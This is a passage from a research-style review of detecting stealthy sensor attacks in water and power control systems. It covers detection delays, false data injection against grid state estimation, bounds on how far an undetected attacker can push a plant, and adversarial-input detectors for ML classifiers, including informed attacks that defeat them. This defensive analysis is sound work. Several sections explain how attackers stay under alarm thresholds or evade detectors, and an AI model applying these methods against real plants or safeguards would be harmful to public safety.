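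These models may also be quicker, though the evidence here comes from a single attack. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) scores changes in the joint distribution of the sensor readings. During a long attack on SWaT's water levels, its detector raised an alarm after 43.5 seconds, compared with 88 and 112.5 seconds for two neural networks. Slow falsification remains difficult to detect, even for a model of cause and effect. *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security* (2025) reports a detection rate, apparently the share of attacks detected, of 83% for slow sensor manipulation in SWaT and 100% for attacks on the physical process.

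Learning the dependencies takes a lot of computing. One of Blakely's causal detectors could not finish learning 20 channels in 30 minutes, and the others used at most 30 of the plant's 143. A detector misses attacks on channels it doesn't read. Some detectors also depend heavily on their settings. Wolsing and colleagues tried thousands of random settings on SWaT and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacked samples found. Learned limits had a median F1 of 0.80 and a best of 0.82, while TABOR had a median of 0.15 and a best of 0.79.

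In Blakely's tests of replay attacks, the best detector in each family flagged essentially none of the replayed samples at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The replayed samples were genuine old readings, so they fit both the limits and the learned patterns.

### Network traffic and message timing

A network detector examines the messages that carry the readings. Controllers and the SCADA system exchange the same messages over and over, at nearly regular intervals. *IPAL* (2021), which rebuilt eight published detectors to compare them, includes one that learns the normal gap $d$ between messages of the same type. It computes two scores over the last $n$ gaps:

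$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad R = d_{\max} - d_{\min}$$

One detector raises an alarm when the mean or range of the time gaps between messages leaves its normal limits. A flood of extra messages shortens the mean gap, and in *IPAL*'s test the mean check flagged over 99.9% of these messages with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Another detector learns the order of messages by estimating the probability $P(b \mid a)$ that message $b$ follows message $a$. It raises an alarm for a sequence that never occurs in normal traffic.

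The two checks catch different attacks, so neither replaces the other. In one recording, an attacker intercepted messages between two devices and changed their values. The mean-gap check flagged 98% of the altered messages, probably because the interception delayed them, while the order check flagged none. In a recording of forged and altered substation messages, the order check flagged 95% and the mean-gap check flagged none.

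Lenz, Weidmann and Henze similarly compared network and process detectors in *Poster: Towards Selecting Threat Appropriate Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026). They scored from 0 to 1 how well the alarms covered each type of attack on a water test rig, ignoring false alarms. For attacks that overwhelm a device with traffic, a network detector based on message timing scored 0.87 and a detector based on process rules scored 0.55. For attacks that stop operators from seeing the state of the plant, the timing detector scored 0.12 and the process detector scored 0.77.

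Network detectors can also give an earlier warning. According to *Sherlock* (2025), a dataset paper on power grids, they may notice an unfamiliar device joining the network before it changes anything. A process detector can expose a compromised remote unit that confirms commands without carrying them out, even though its messages look normal. Neither detector is likely to spot altered firmware before it acts. That requires checking the device itself.

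Message timing is less dependable on wireless links. In a simulation by Lenz, Raab and colleagues, messages on one link arrived every 100 ms on average by both cable and radio, but the standard deviation was 0.02 ms by cable and 0.67 ms by radio with interference. A timing detector trained on the cable data would flag the interference as an attack.

### A level sensor that drifts

Suppose an attacker falsifies the level sensor of a waterworks tank with a floor area of 200 square metres. Water flows in and out at the same rate, 400 cubic metres an hour, so the true level stays at 3.000 metres. The sensor reports every 30 seconds, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 5 mm. The attacker adds 1 mm to the first reading, 2 mm to the second, and so on, so the reported level drifts upward by 12 cm an hour. One attack in the SWaT recording moved a level reading 30 times faster, by 1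 mm each second, according to *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026).

The controller closes the inlet when the level reads 3.6 metres and reopens it at 2.0 metres. A fixed alarm set at 3.8 metres stays silent because the reading reaches 3.6 metres after five hours, the controller closes the inlet, and the reading starts to fall. From then on, the tank drains lower in each cycle before the controller reopens the inlet. After about 17 hours the false addition to the reading has grown to 2 metres, and the tank can run empty while the display still shows 2.0. Adepu and Mathur demonstrated this result on SWaT by holding a level signal constant. The tank emptied, the flow fell to zero and the pump became noisy.

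The tank rule exposes the drift much sooner. For this tank, a surplus inflow of 24 cubic metres an hour raises the level by 1 mm per reading. The flow meters show no surplus, so the expected level stays at 3.000 metres. After 12 readings, the measured level is 3.012 metres, apart from noise, and the residual is

$$3.012 - 3.000 = 0.012 \text{ metres, or } 12 \text{ mm.}$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a single residual must exceed 16.5 mm to raise an alarm. The drift alone would take 17 readings to reach that threshold, but noise usually pushes a residual over it earlier, after 12 readings on average.

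The table compares this detector with others at the same false-positive rate, which means about three false alarms a day for every detector except the fixed limit.

| Detector | What it compares the reading with | Average time to first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 3.8 metres | Never |
| One-step prediction | The previous reading plus the net inflow since then | 7 hours |
| Kalman filter | An estimate that moves 30% of the way towards each new reading | 2.5 hours |
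| Second level sensor | An equally noisy, honest sensor on the same tank | 8 minutes |
| Running tank balance | A trusted starting level plus all the net inflow since then | 6 minutes |

The running balance detects the manipulation first because it doesn't use the falsified signal to calculate its expected value after the start. The one-step prediction restarts from the latest false reading each time, so its residual averages only 1 mm. The Kalman filter's residual levels off at 3.3 mm, still below the noise. Applying CUSUM to the running balance would raise the alarm a minute or two earlier.

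A neural forecaster may do nearly as well as the balance if it has learned how the flows change the level, but it will do as badly as the one-step prediction if it mostly copies the last reading. Basic PCA would not help much, since levels of 3.0 and 3.1 metres are equally normal when the flows are equal, though it would detect a disagreement with a second level sensor. A network detector would catch the attack only if the attacker disturbed the messages in transit, because a compromised sensor sends its false readings on time and in order.

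The six-minute result depends on accurate flow meters. If one of them were wrong by 1%, the expected level would drift by 20 mm an hour and cause a false alarm. The waterworks would have to reset the balance to the measured level periodically, and each reset would build into the balance any false addition that had accumulated by then.

### Tracing an alarm to a sensor

When readings violate the tank rule, any of three instruments could be wrong. The same residual would appear if the inflow meter read 24 cubic metres an hour too low or the outflow meter read the same amount too high. An engineer could test the meters against other rules, for example by checking that the inflow matches the flow leaving the filters upstream. If both meters pass, the level sensor is probably wrong.

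A learned detector gives only a total score over dozens of sensors, with no rule to start from. The usual approach is to rank the sensors by prediction error, $e_j = (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$, and inspect the one with the largest error. Attribution methods from other areas of machine learning instead estimate how much each input contributed to the score. SHAP and LEMNA, for instance, make many small changes to the inputs and measure how the output changes.

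Ranking devices by error often fails to identify the manipulated one, although in an early test the right sensor was among the few with the highest errors in eight of ten SWaT attacks. Fung and colleagues later tested five detectors on 156 manipulations of sensors and actuators, 67 from SWaT and WADI and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. The manipulated device had the largest error in 39% of the manipulations detected by the best detector and 8% of those detected by the worst. It was among the ten devices with the largest errors in only 35% to 72% of cases.

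Identifying the manipulated device is difficult partly because of timing. In one SWaT attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor made the plant shut down a filtering sequence. The detector raised its alarm more than 100 seconds later, when many other readings had also become abnormal in response. If an alarm comes very early, most of the 50 readings the detector has just used are from before the attack. When Fung and colleagues ran the explanation method LEMNA at the moment of the alarm, it ranked the manipulated device in the top 25% on average. This improved to the top 11% when LEMNA's data began exactly with the attack, but operators can't rely on that figure because they don't know when an attack began. Averaging several methods worked best, preferably 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. Valves and pumps that can only be on or off were among the hardest devices to identify.

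Later methods have not solved the problem. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives results for 24 SWaT attacks. The method's top three suggestions included every manipulated device in seven attacks, only some of them in another seven, and none in ten. One of those ten was the attack that moved a level reading by 1 mm a second.

Finding the attacked part of a plant is easier than finding the exact device. *ShaTS* (2025) adapts SHAP to time series. When an attacker manipulated the inlet valve in SWaT's first stage, ShaTS ranked the neighbouring level and flow sensors highest and left out the valve. But it assigned 60% of the total blame to the first stage, compared with 34% for ordinary SHAP.

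Maps of sensor dependencies may help operators follow an attack's effects, but they don't necessarily show where it started. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) traces a compromised SWaT level sensor through a map whose links have no direction, so an engineer has to use knowledge of the control logic to separate cause from effect.

Fung and colleagues also asked seven people who work with industrial control systems to rate how useful imperfect suggestions would be, from 1 to 5. A list of all 34 sensors and actuators scored 2.4. Shortlists scored lower if they left out the manipulated device about as often as error ranking did, from 1.3 for two devices to 2.1 for 20. With error rates close to those of the best combined method, shortlists of five or more devices scored higher than the full list, and a list of 20 scored 3.1.

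## How much harm can an attacker do without raising an alarm?

An attacker who knows how the detector works can try to avoid setting off the alarm that would prompt operators to trace a manipulated sensor. Detection rates measured on recorded attacks poorly predict how well the detector will work against this attacker, who can design a new attack to stay below whatever threshold the site chooses. A guaranteed limit on how far the attacker can push the plant before the alarm sounds is more useful. Engineers can calculate this limit for some detectors, but others have none.

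### False data in power-grid estimates

A grid control centre collects readings from many meters and uses them to calculate the state of the grid, mainly the voltage angle at each bus (a junction of lines, generators and customers). Engineers call this state estimation. In its simplified linear form, the readings are

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ lists the $m$ meter readings, $x$ lists the $n$ state variables and $e$ lists the measurement errors. The matrix $H$ depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are more meters than state variables, so the control centre can partly check the readings against each other. It finds the state $\hat{x}$ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the residual $z - H\hat{x}$ is too large. A reading from one broken meter is usually inconsistent with the others and enlarges the residual.

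Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that some false data do not change the residual at all. The best fit is $\hat{x} = Kz$, where $K = (H^{\mathsf T} W H)^{-1} H^{\mathsf T} W$ and $W$ gives more weight to accurate meters. Multiplying out shows that $KH$ is the identity matrix. Suppose the attacker adds $Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any list of $n$ numbers. The new estimate and the new residual are

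$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = K(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

$$z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The estimate is now wrong by $c$, but the residual is the same as before. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the false readings are exactly what the meters would show if the true state were $x + c$. Mathematically, the false component lies in the column space of $H$.

For example, suppose one line carries 100 megawatts into a substation and two lines carry 60 and 40 megawatts out. If an attacker raises the 60-megawatt reading to 70, the readings no longer balance. If the attacker also raises the incoming reading to 110, they balance again, and operators think two of the lines are each carrying 10 megawatts more than they are.

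An attacker may need to control only a few meters. Liu and colleagues simulated a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. In most cases, controlling ten meters was enough to change one chosen state variable by a chosen amount.

The attack is harder in practice than in theory. The attacker has to know $H$, which changes whenever a line fails or goes out for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are in guarded substations. The linear model is also an approximation that becomes less accurate in large grids, so false data built on it may not fit the real grid exactly, though it can still pass the test if the mismatch is within normal measurement error.

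### Which meters to protect

The defender doesn't have to protect every meter. An attacker can't alter a protected reading, so the false component must be zero there. If $H_P$ contains the rows of $H$ that belong to protected meters, the attacker needs a nonzero $c$ for which

$$H_P\, c = 0$$

No such $c$ exists if the protected readings alone determine the whole state, which takes at least $n$ protected meters. Liu and colleagues proved that with fewer, an attacker who can alter all the unprotected meters can always make an undetectable attack.

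In the substation example, the two outgoing flows determine the incoming flow, so $n$ is 2 and the defender must protect two of the three meters. Any two are enough. If the defender protects only the incoming meter, the attacker can still change the outgoing readings to 70 and 30.

The 300-bus grid has about 300 state variables, so its operator would have to protect about 300 of the 1,122 meters, or slightly more than a quarter. Each protected meter must add information that the others don't provide. For instance, meters at the two ends of the same line count as one because they provide nearly the same information. Even with the right meters protected, the attacker could alter unprotected readings by amounts small enough to pass as noise.

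### Attacks with no alarms and attacks with normal alarms

*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of stealthy attack. A zero-alarm attack keeps the detector's score at or below its threshold, so there are no alarms. A hidden attack causes alarms exactly as often as false alarms occur in normal operation. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the plant model and the detector, and can read and alter every sensor at every moment. Few real attackers would have this much knowledge and access, but a plant that can tolerate such an attacker can also tolerate weaker ones.

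A zero-alarm attack might be detectable because the usual false alarms would stop too. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the waterworks detector normally raises about three false alarms a day. If these are independent, two days without any would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. A site could set an alert for such a gap, though operators who weren't looking for it could easily take the lack of alarms as good news.

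A hidden attack does not have this weakness, and there is no limit to the harm it can do. An ordinary threshold test records that a score was too high but not by how much, so an attacker who is allowed three alarms a day could make the false data behind those alarms as large as they liked. A person who investigated would probably notice an absurd reading, so the problem lies in counting alarms without investigating them. Adding a second, much higher threshold that always prompted an investigation would again limit the harm.

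### The limit under a chi-squared test and under CUSUM

*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) calculates how far an attack that raises no alarms can push a Kalman filter's estimate from the truth. The paper's chi-squared test raises an alarm when the score $g$, the combined squared residual, exceeds a threshold $\alpha$. With one sensor, the attacker can therefore hold the residual at $\sqrt{\alpha}$ standard deviations, always in the same direction. At each step, the filter corrects its estimate towards the false reading.

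The total depends on how the process behaves when left alone. Let $f$ be the share of a disturbance that remains after one step without any control, $L$ the strength of the filter's correction and $\sigma$ the normal standard deviation of the residual. The size of the error $\epsilon$ that the attack causes follows

$$\epsilon_{k+1} = f\epsilon_k + L\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}$$

If $f$ is less than 1, the contributions form a geometric series, and their sum cannot exceed

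$$\epsilon_{\max} = \frac{L\sigma\sqrt{\alpha}}{1-f}$$

The formula for several sensors has the same form, with matrices in place of the numbers.

Murguia and Ruths's version of CUSUM adds $g$ to a running score at each step, subtracts a fixed allowance $b$, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If there is no alarm during $N$ steps, then

$$g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N \le Nb + \tau$$

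The average $g$ can therefore exceed $b$ by at most $\tau/N$, which shrinks towards zero as the attack continues. In the long run, $\sqrt{b}$ replaces $\sqrt{\alpha}$ in the limit, so the chi-squared test leaves the attacker more room by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\alpha / b}$$

They applied this to a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors, setting both tests to a false-positive rate of 2%. This gave $\alpha = 9.83$, and they chose $b = 6$, so the chi-squared test allowed a deviation 1.28 times as large as the other test did. A smaller allowance $b$ would have increased this factor. With $b = 3.15$, which the paper also includes for the same false-positive rate, it would be about 1.8.

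CUSUM leaves less room because it distinguishes lasting deviations from brief ones. A chi-squared test must let nearly every noise spike pass without an alarm, so $\alpha$ must be well above the average score. An attacker can then keep the score just below $\alpha$ all the time, which noise never does. CUSUM's allowance $b$ only has to exceed the average score, which equals the number of sensors. Raising $\tau$ reduces false alarms, and the attacker can use the extra room only once. With one sensor and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, $\alpha$ is 10.8 and $b$ can be just above 1, so the factor approaches 3.3.

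If the allowance is very close to the minimum, however, a small error in the plant model could make the score climb during normal operation and cause false alarms. Another advantage of CUSUM is that an attacker who wants to use all the available room must know the current running score, which the plant does not need to send over the network.

### Why a tank may have no limit

The formula for the limit works only if $f$ is less than 1, which means the process recovers from a disturbance by itself. A warm vessel recovers by cooling. A water tank doesn't recover, because extra water stays in it until something removes it. Its $f$ is 1, so the denominator is zero, and the possible error grows for as long as the attack lasts.

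What the detector compares the reading with then matters more than the statistical test. Take the tank from the previous section, with the same false-positive rate of 0.1%. A zero-alarm attacker could add much more than the 1 mm per reading in that example:

| Detector | Largest false addition after one hour | Does it keep growing? |
|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction | 2.8 metres | Yes |
| Kalman filter | 0.65 metres | Yes |
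| Second level sensor, which the attacker can read but not alter | 23 mm | No |
| Running tank balance with trusted flow meters | 16.5 mm | No |

The first two detectors guarantee almost nothing, since an attacker can hide a dangerous change in the level within an hour. The other two compare the reading with something the attacker can't influence. Using CUSUM on the running balance would lower its long-run limit to just over 5 mm.

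Resetting the balance weakens the guarantee. If the waterworks resets it to the measured level every day, the attacker gains up to another 16.5 mm each time, or about half a metre in a month. Measuring the level by hand at each reset would prevent this.

### Judging detectors by the deviation they allow

Most tests of detectors plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate. This is useless for attacks that adapt to stay below any threshold, because their detection rate is zero by definition. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed plotting the greatest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms. A detector is better if it allows less deviation at the same false-alarm rate.

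Researchers tested stealthy attacks on a room-sized, six-stage water treatment testbed. In one tank, the controller closed the inlet at 0.8 metres and the tank overflowed at 1.1, so the attacker had to hide an error of 0.3 metres to cause a spill. Across 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, a test that took earlier readings into account kept the error below 0.3 metres when set to one false alarm per 170 minutes. A test that judged each reading separately allowed a spill unless its threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms.

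One false alarm per 170 minutes is more than eight a day for a single detector. This rate is a rough estimate because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, enough time for only about three false alarms. The ranking of the two tests is probably more reliable than the exact rate, since it agrees with the theory.

Tests with simple attacks can be misleading, as experiments on the same testbed showed. A linear model of the water's acidity, combined with a test with memory, detected every simple attack the researchers tried. An attacker who adapted to the detector could still push the pH below 5, acidic enough to damage the filter membranes. This took less than three minutes with a more detailed linear model and more than five with the best nonlinear model, but no model could prevent the damage indefinitely. In these tests, the detectors also raised false alarms at least every few minutes,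 which no operator would accept.

Attackers found it harder to hide false commands to equipment than false readings, because they can choose a reading exactly but can't predict exactly how a real pump and the water will respond to a command. In simulations, a controller that corrected for accumulated error also limited the harm from hidden attacks on equipment.

### Concealment experiments

The worst-case calculations assume the attacker has access to every sensor and a perfect model. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested attackers with less access against autoencoders and similar detectors. Altering four of 82 WADI readings cut recall, the share of attack samples detected, from 0.68 to 0.12. A long attack might still raise an alarm at that rate. In a live test at the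 WADI plant, however, the detector caught four of five manipulations without concealment and none with it, but the attacker in that test could alter every reading.

Replaying old readings worked less well for an attacker with limited access. On simulated data from another water network, replay failed to hide attacks unless the attacker controlled about 95% of the readings. With fewer, the old readings clashed with the live ones and caused more alarms than no concealment at all. Keeping even a few sensors out of an attacker's reach can therefore help a defender, but not always. On the WADI data, replaying a few well-chosen readings lowered recall.

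### Authenticated sensors

With each reading, an authenticated sensor sends a short code calculated from the reading, the time and a secret key. The receiver, which has the key, recalculates the code and rejects the reading if the codes differ. An attacker on the network can't alter a reading without causing a mismatch, and the receiver can detect a replayed reading from its time stamp. Authentication can therefore provide the protected meters that state estimation needs.

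The main obstacle is old equipment. Erba and colleagues point out that plants contain decades-old field devices that support neither authentication nor encryption. Replacing them costs money and may require stopping the process. Someone also has to manage the keys, and in a substation the time spent checking an authentication code counts towards the 3 ms limit for a trip order.

Authentication shows where a reading came from but not whether it is true. A compromised sensor will attach a valid authentication code to a false reading, and so will an uncompromised temperature sensor that someone has warmed with a heater. The code also protects a reading only until the receiver checks it. If that check happens at the edge of the control network, an attacker inside the historian or the detector's computer can alter the readings afterwards.

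Some researchers have tried to identify sensors by small differences in their noise, without cryptography. According to an abstract listed by CPS-VO, an online library for cyber-physical systems research, this method recognised many sensors at SWaT and WADI with over 90% accuracy and detected a class of zero-alarm attacks designed to get past statistical detectors. The method could suit old devices because it uses readings they already send. But at exactly 90% accuracy, a plant that checked each sensor once an hour would misidentify each one more than twice a day, so it would need to combine many checks before raising an alarm.

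### Independent measurements

A second sensor helps if an attacker who controls the first can't also control the second. At the waterworks, that would mean connecting the second level sensor to a different controller and network, and preferably buying it from a different manufacturer. Two sensors on the same controller would protect against a broken sensor but not against someone who had taken over the controller.

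The comparison needs no model of the plant, so it keeps working when the process changes. It can't detect differences smaller than the combined noise of the sensors, so the tank attacker could still hide 23 mm. Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) note in *Grounds for Suspicion* that adding sensors to an existing system is often difficult and expensive. For slow processes, an operator can cheaply check the level with a measuring stick instead. One measurement per eight-hour shift would have caught the original drift of 12 cm an hour, but it would be too slow for an attack that could overfill the tank in 45 minutes.

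### Secret test signals

Watermarking adds a small random signal to the control commands and checks whether it shows up in the readings. The waterworks might make a pump run slightly faster or slower at random moments. Live readings from the flow meter would reflect these changes, while replayed readings would contain the changes from an earlier day.

A stronger signal makes detection faster. If the changes in pump speed move the flow reading by one standard deviation of its noise, CUSUM would detect a missing response in about 8 minutes, based on the earlier figures for one false alarm a day. Halving the signal would disturb the process less but increase the delay to about 32 minutes.

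Azzam and colleagues warn that the loss of control performance may be unacceptable in safety-critical systems. Pumps and valves that can only be on or off are a particular problem because they can't make small changes. Urbina and colleagues ruled out switching their testbed's pumps rapidly because it would have damaged the pumps.

Watermarking also fails to detect several attacks. An attacker who adds a constant to a live reading leaves the response to the test signal intact. An attacker who can read the commands and has a good model of the plant can add the expected response to fake readings. Watermarking can also check only sensors that respond to something the plant controls. The waterworks' pumps don't affect how muddy the river is, so watermarking can't protect the turbidity reading that the dosing model relies on.

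### Randomness tests on residuals

Normal residuals scatter randomly on both sides of zero, but an attacker who keeps pushing in one direction makes them less random. Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020), in *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, check for this with two tests on a sliding window of recent residuals. One compares the sizes and number of positive and negative residuals. The other counts how often the residuals switch between rising and falling, since too many or too few switches suggest that their order isn't random.

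In a simulation of a small ground vehicle, all detectors were set to a false-positive rate of 5%. During an attack that shifted the residuals slightly to one side, the first randomness test raised an alarm 99.8% of the time, while a simple threshold and CUSUM stayed at about 4%. During an attack with a repeating pattern, the second randomness test raised an alarm 100% of the time, while the others stayed near 5%. Each randomness test missed the attack that the other caught, and a third attack passed both but set off CUSUM, so these tests can supplement the usual ones but not replace them.

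The tests are cheap because they need only software and existing readings. Their main drawback is delay. The simulation used a window of 100 readings, which takes 5 seconds to fill on the vehicle but 50 minutes at the waterworks. With a shorter window, the tests react faster but miss subtler attacks.

An attacker who knows both tests can still hold the residual at the alarm threshold about 29% of the time. With one sensor and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this limits the attacker's average push to about 1 standard deviation, compared with 3.3 under a simple threshold. CUSUM on its own allows roughly the same push. A plant may also have more false alarms than the vehicle did, because both tests, like CUSUM, assume that successive residuals are independent.

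### Warning before there is evidence

Azzam and colleagues instead calculate whether a hidden attack could cause damage from the plant's current state, and how soon. Their system warns operators when the danger is close, even if no reading looks suspicious. In a simulated chemical plant, an attacker slowly falsified a reactor's level reading, and the reactor overflowed about a day and a half later without a chi-squared test raising any alarm. The system gave its high-level warning 19 hours before the overflow. In a second attack, on the reactor's pressure, the warning came 13 hours before the damage.

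These warnings depend on how vulnerable the plant is, so they can appear when there is no attack. In the first simulation, a low-level warning was on most of the time before the attack began. Azzam and colleagues suggest collecting extra data, such as access records and controller settings, when the warning is low-level, and taking measures like switching to a trusted backup controller only when it is high-level.

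## Can a model's inputs be checked for alterations meant to fool it?

Stealthy sensor attacks unfold over many readings, but some AI models process one input at a time. At the imaginary waterworks, a vision model might classify a photo of the pump room as "wet floor" or "dry floor". In the SOC, another model might classify a program file or a network flow (a summary of one exchange between two computers) as malicious or harmless. These classifiers give each possible class a probability and output the most probable one.

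An input check tries to catch adversarial inputs by scoring how suspicious each input is. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the input and a person reviews it. Researchers have mostly tested these checks on small photographs, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to industrial plants.

### Four kinds of check

Before choosing a class, a classifier turns the input into a long list of internal numbers called features. A distance check measures how far these features lie from those of the training data. Let $h(x)$ be the features of input $x$, $\mu_c$ the average features of training inputs in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ a matrix describing how the features normally vary together. A common score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

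$$s = \min_c\; (h(x)-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

This check applies the chi-squared score from power-grid monitoring to features instead of residuals. An altered photo of a puddle may be classified as "dry floor" but have features unlike those of any real dry floor.

The distance check adds little computing time because the classifier has already computed the features. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, timed one at 6.1 ms per image on a data-centre GPU, including the time to run the model, compared with 5.9 ms for checking only whether the model was confident. However, *GraphRectify* (2026), by the same two researchers, points out that replacing the classifier can change both the number and the distribution of the features, so someone then has to refit the check.

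Another approach is to compare the classifier's prediction with its prediction for a simplified copy $\tilde{x}$, such as a blurred version or one with fewer colours. Adversarial changes are often finely tuned, so blurring may destroy them while the picture stays recognisable. If $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, the score is

$$s = \sum_c |p_c(x) - p_c(\tilde{x})|$$

Suppose the model gives "dry floor" 95% for the original photo and 30% for the blurred one. With two classes, each probability changes by 0.65, so the score is 1.3 out of a maximum of 2. Each copy requires another run of the model. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector, which combines three slightly changed copies with other measurements, took 29.3 ms per image, or 12.8 ms without the copies. The copies seem worth the extra time because, in one test at a false-positive rate of 5%, adding them to the detector's basic measurements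 raised the share of altered images it found from 74% to 88%. But the attacker in that test did not try to evade the detector.

An ensemble is a group of separately trained classifiers that judge the same input. One way to score their disagreement is mutual information, which *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (2026) lists among the standard measures of a model's uncertainty. For $K$ classifiers with predictions $p^{(k)}$ and average prediction $\bar{p}$, it is

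$$s = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p^{(k)}), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The score is zero when all the classifiers give the same probabilities and highest when each gives a different class a probability of 1. Five classifiers need about five times as much computing as one, though they can run in parallel. Because an alteration that fools one classifier often fools others, the ensemble may agree on the wrong answer and the score may miss the attack.

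The fourth option is a separately trained detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second network, the verifier, to give its own class probabilities $g$. If the classifier chooses class $\hat{y}$, the score is

$$s = 1 - g_{\hat{y}}(x)$$

An input is suspicious if the verifier gives the classifier's choice a low probability. Running both networks took about 0.4 ms per image for the smallest photos and 1.4 ms for larger ones. These networks were much smaller than the model in the other timings, so the figures don't show that a verifier is faster than a distance check. Any of these checks would be fast enough for a leak camera that takes a photo every 30 seconds.

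### Testing against an informed attacker

An attacker who knows about the check can design an alteration that both passes it and fools the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published detectors against such attackers and defeated all of them.

The record since then is not much better. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count in *AutoAdvExBench* over thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial inputs that later work showed to be ineffective. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even the simplest version of the problem, small changes to an image, is largely unsolved after a decade of work. Breaking a defence may no longer take an expert. In the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest group of AI agents broke 37% of a set of defences taken from real research code. Those agents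 used models from 2025, so current ones probably do better.

In *Learning to Verify*, the attacker targeted each check's own score. The attacker could change each colour value in an image by at most 8 steps out of 255, which is hard to see. The table gives the share of successful adversarial images that each check detected at a 5% false-positive rate, for three standard image sets. In the last row, the limit applied to the total change to the image instead of to each colour value.

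| Check | CIFAR-10 (objects) | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 (objects, larger images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| Distance from training data | 0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Simple detector trained on features | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Verifier | 39% | 42% | 47% |
| Verifier, limit on total change | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62% |

The verifier did better because its training included images designed to get past it. Without them, 99.8% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images got through, compared with 54% with them. The training covered only the first kind of limit, and the benefit almost vanished under the other kind on two of the three image sets. STL-10 was the exception, possibly because its images are larger, so the same total change is spread over more pixels.

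Even the verifier's better results would be hard to use at the waterworks. With a photo every 30 seconds, a 5% false-positive rate means 144 false alarms a day from one camera. A 1% rate would reduce that to 29, but the verifier's detection rate under the first limit then falls to 22–29%.

A study can test a detector against informed attackers and still be too optimistic about how well it works. The detector with three changed copies had an AUC of about 99% on CIFAR-10 against attackers who ignored it. AUC is the chance that a random altered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Against informed attackers, the detector's AUC fell to between 77% and 82%. In the same test, a distance check still reached up to 74%, whereas a similar check in *Learning to Verify* had an AUC of 0.6%, meaning that altered images almost always looked more normal than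 clean ones. The two studies protected different models, but a gap this large suggests that the attack in the first was fairly weak.

### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting adversarial inputs has only a limited advantage over building a classifier that resists them. Researchers often turned to detection because it seemed easier.

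In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a clean input $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it classifies $x$ correctly and, for every altered input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the right class or rejects. Suppose a detector errs on a share $\alpha$ of clean inputs, counting rejections as errors, and is not robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on a share $\beta$. Then there is a classifier, with no option to reject, that errs on at most a share $\alpha$ of clean inputs and fails to be robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ on at most a share $\beta$.

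The classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the input. If the detector gives a class, the classifier gives the same one.
2. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and gives that input's class. If there is none, it guesses.

To see why this works, take a clean input $x$ on which the detector is robust, and let an attacker change it to $\hat{x}$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. If the detector gives $\hat{x}$ a class, robustness guarantees that it is the right one. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality gives

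$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$$

So $x'$ is also close enough to $x$ for the detector to be robust there. Since the detector accepts $x'$, it must classify $x'$ correctly.

Error-correcting codes, which protect messages from noise, follow the same logic. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither 000 nor 111. If it flips only one, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearer valid message. In Tramèr's theorem, clean inputs correspond to valid messages, and the attacker's changes correspond to noise.

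The search makes the classifier far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 colour values, and if each can move up to 4 steps in either direction, the number of candidates has more than 2,900 digits. Tramèr also proved the reverse: a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a similarly slow detector robust at $\varepsilon$. So if computing time didn't matter, letting a defence reject inputs would only double the size of alteration it could withstand.

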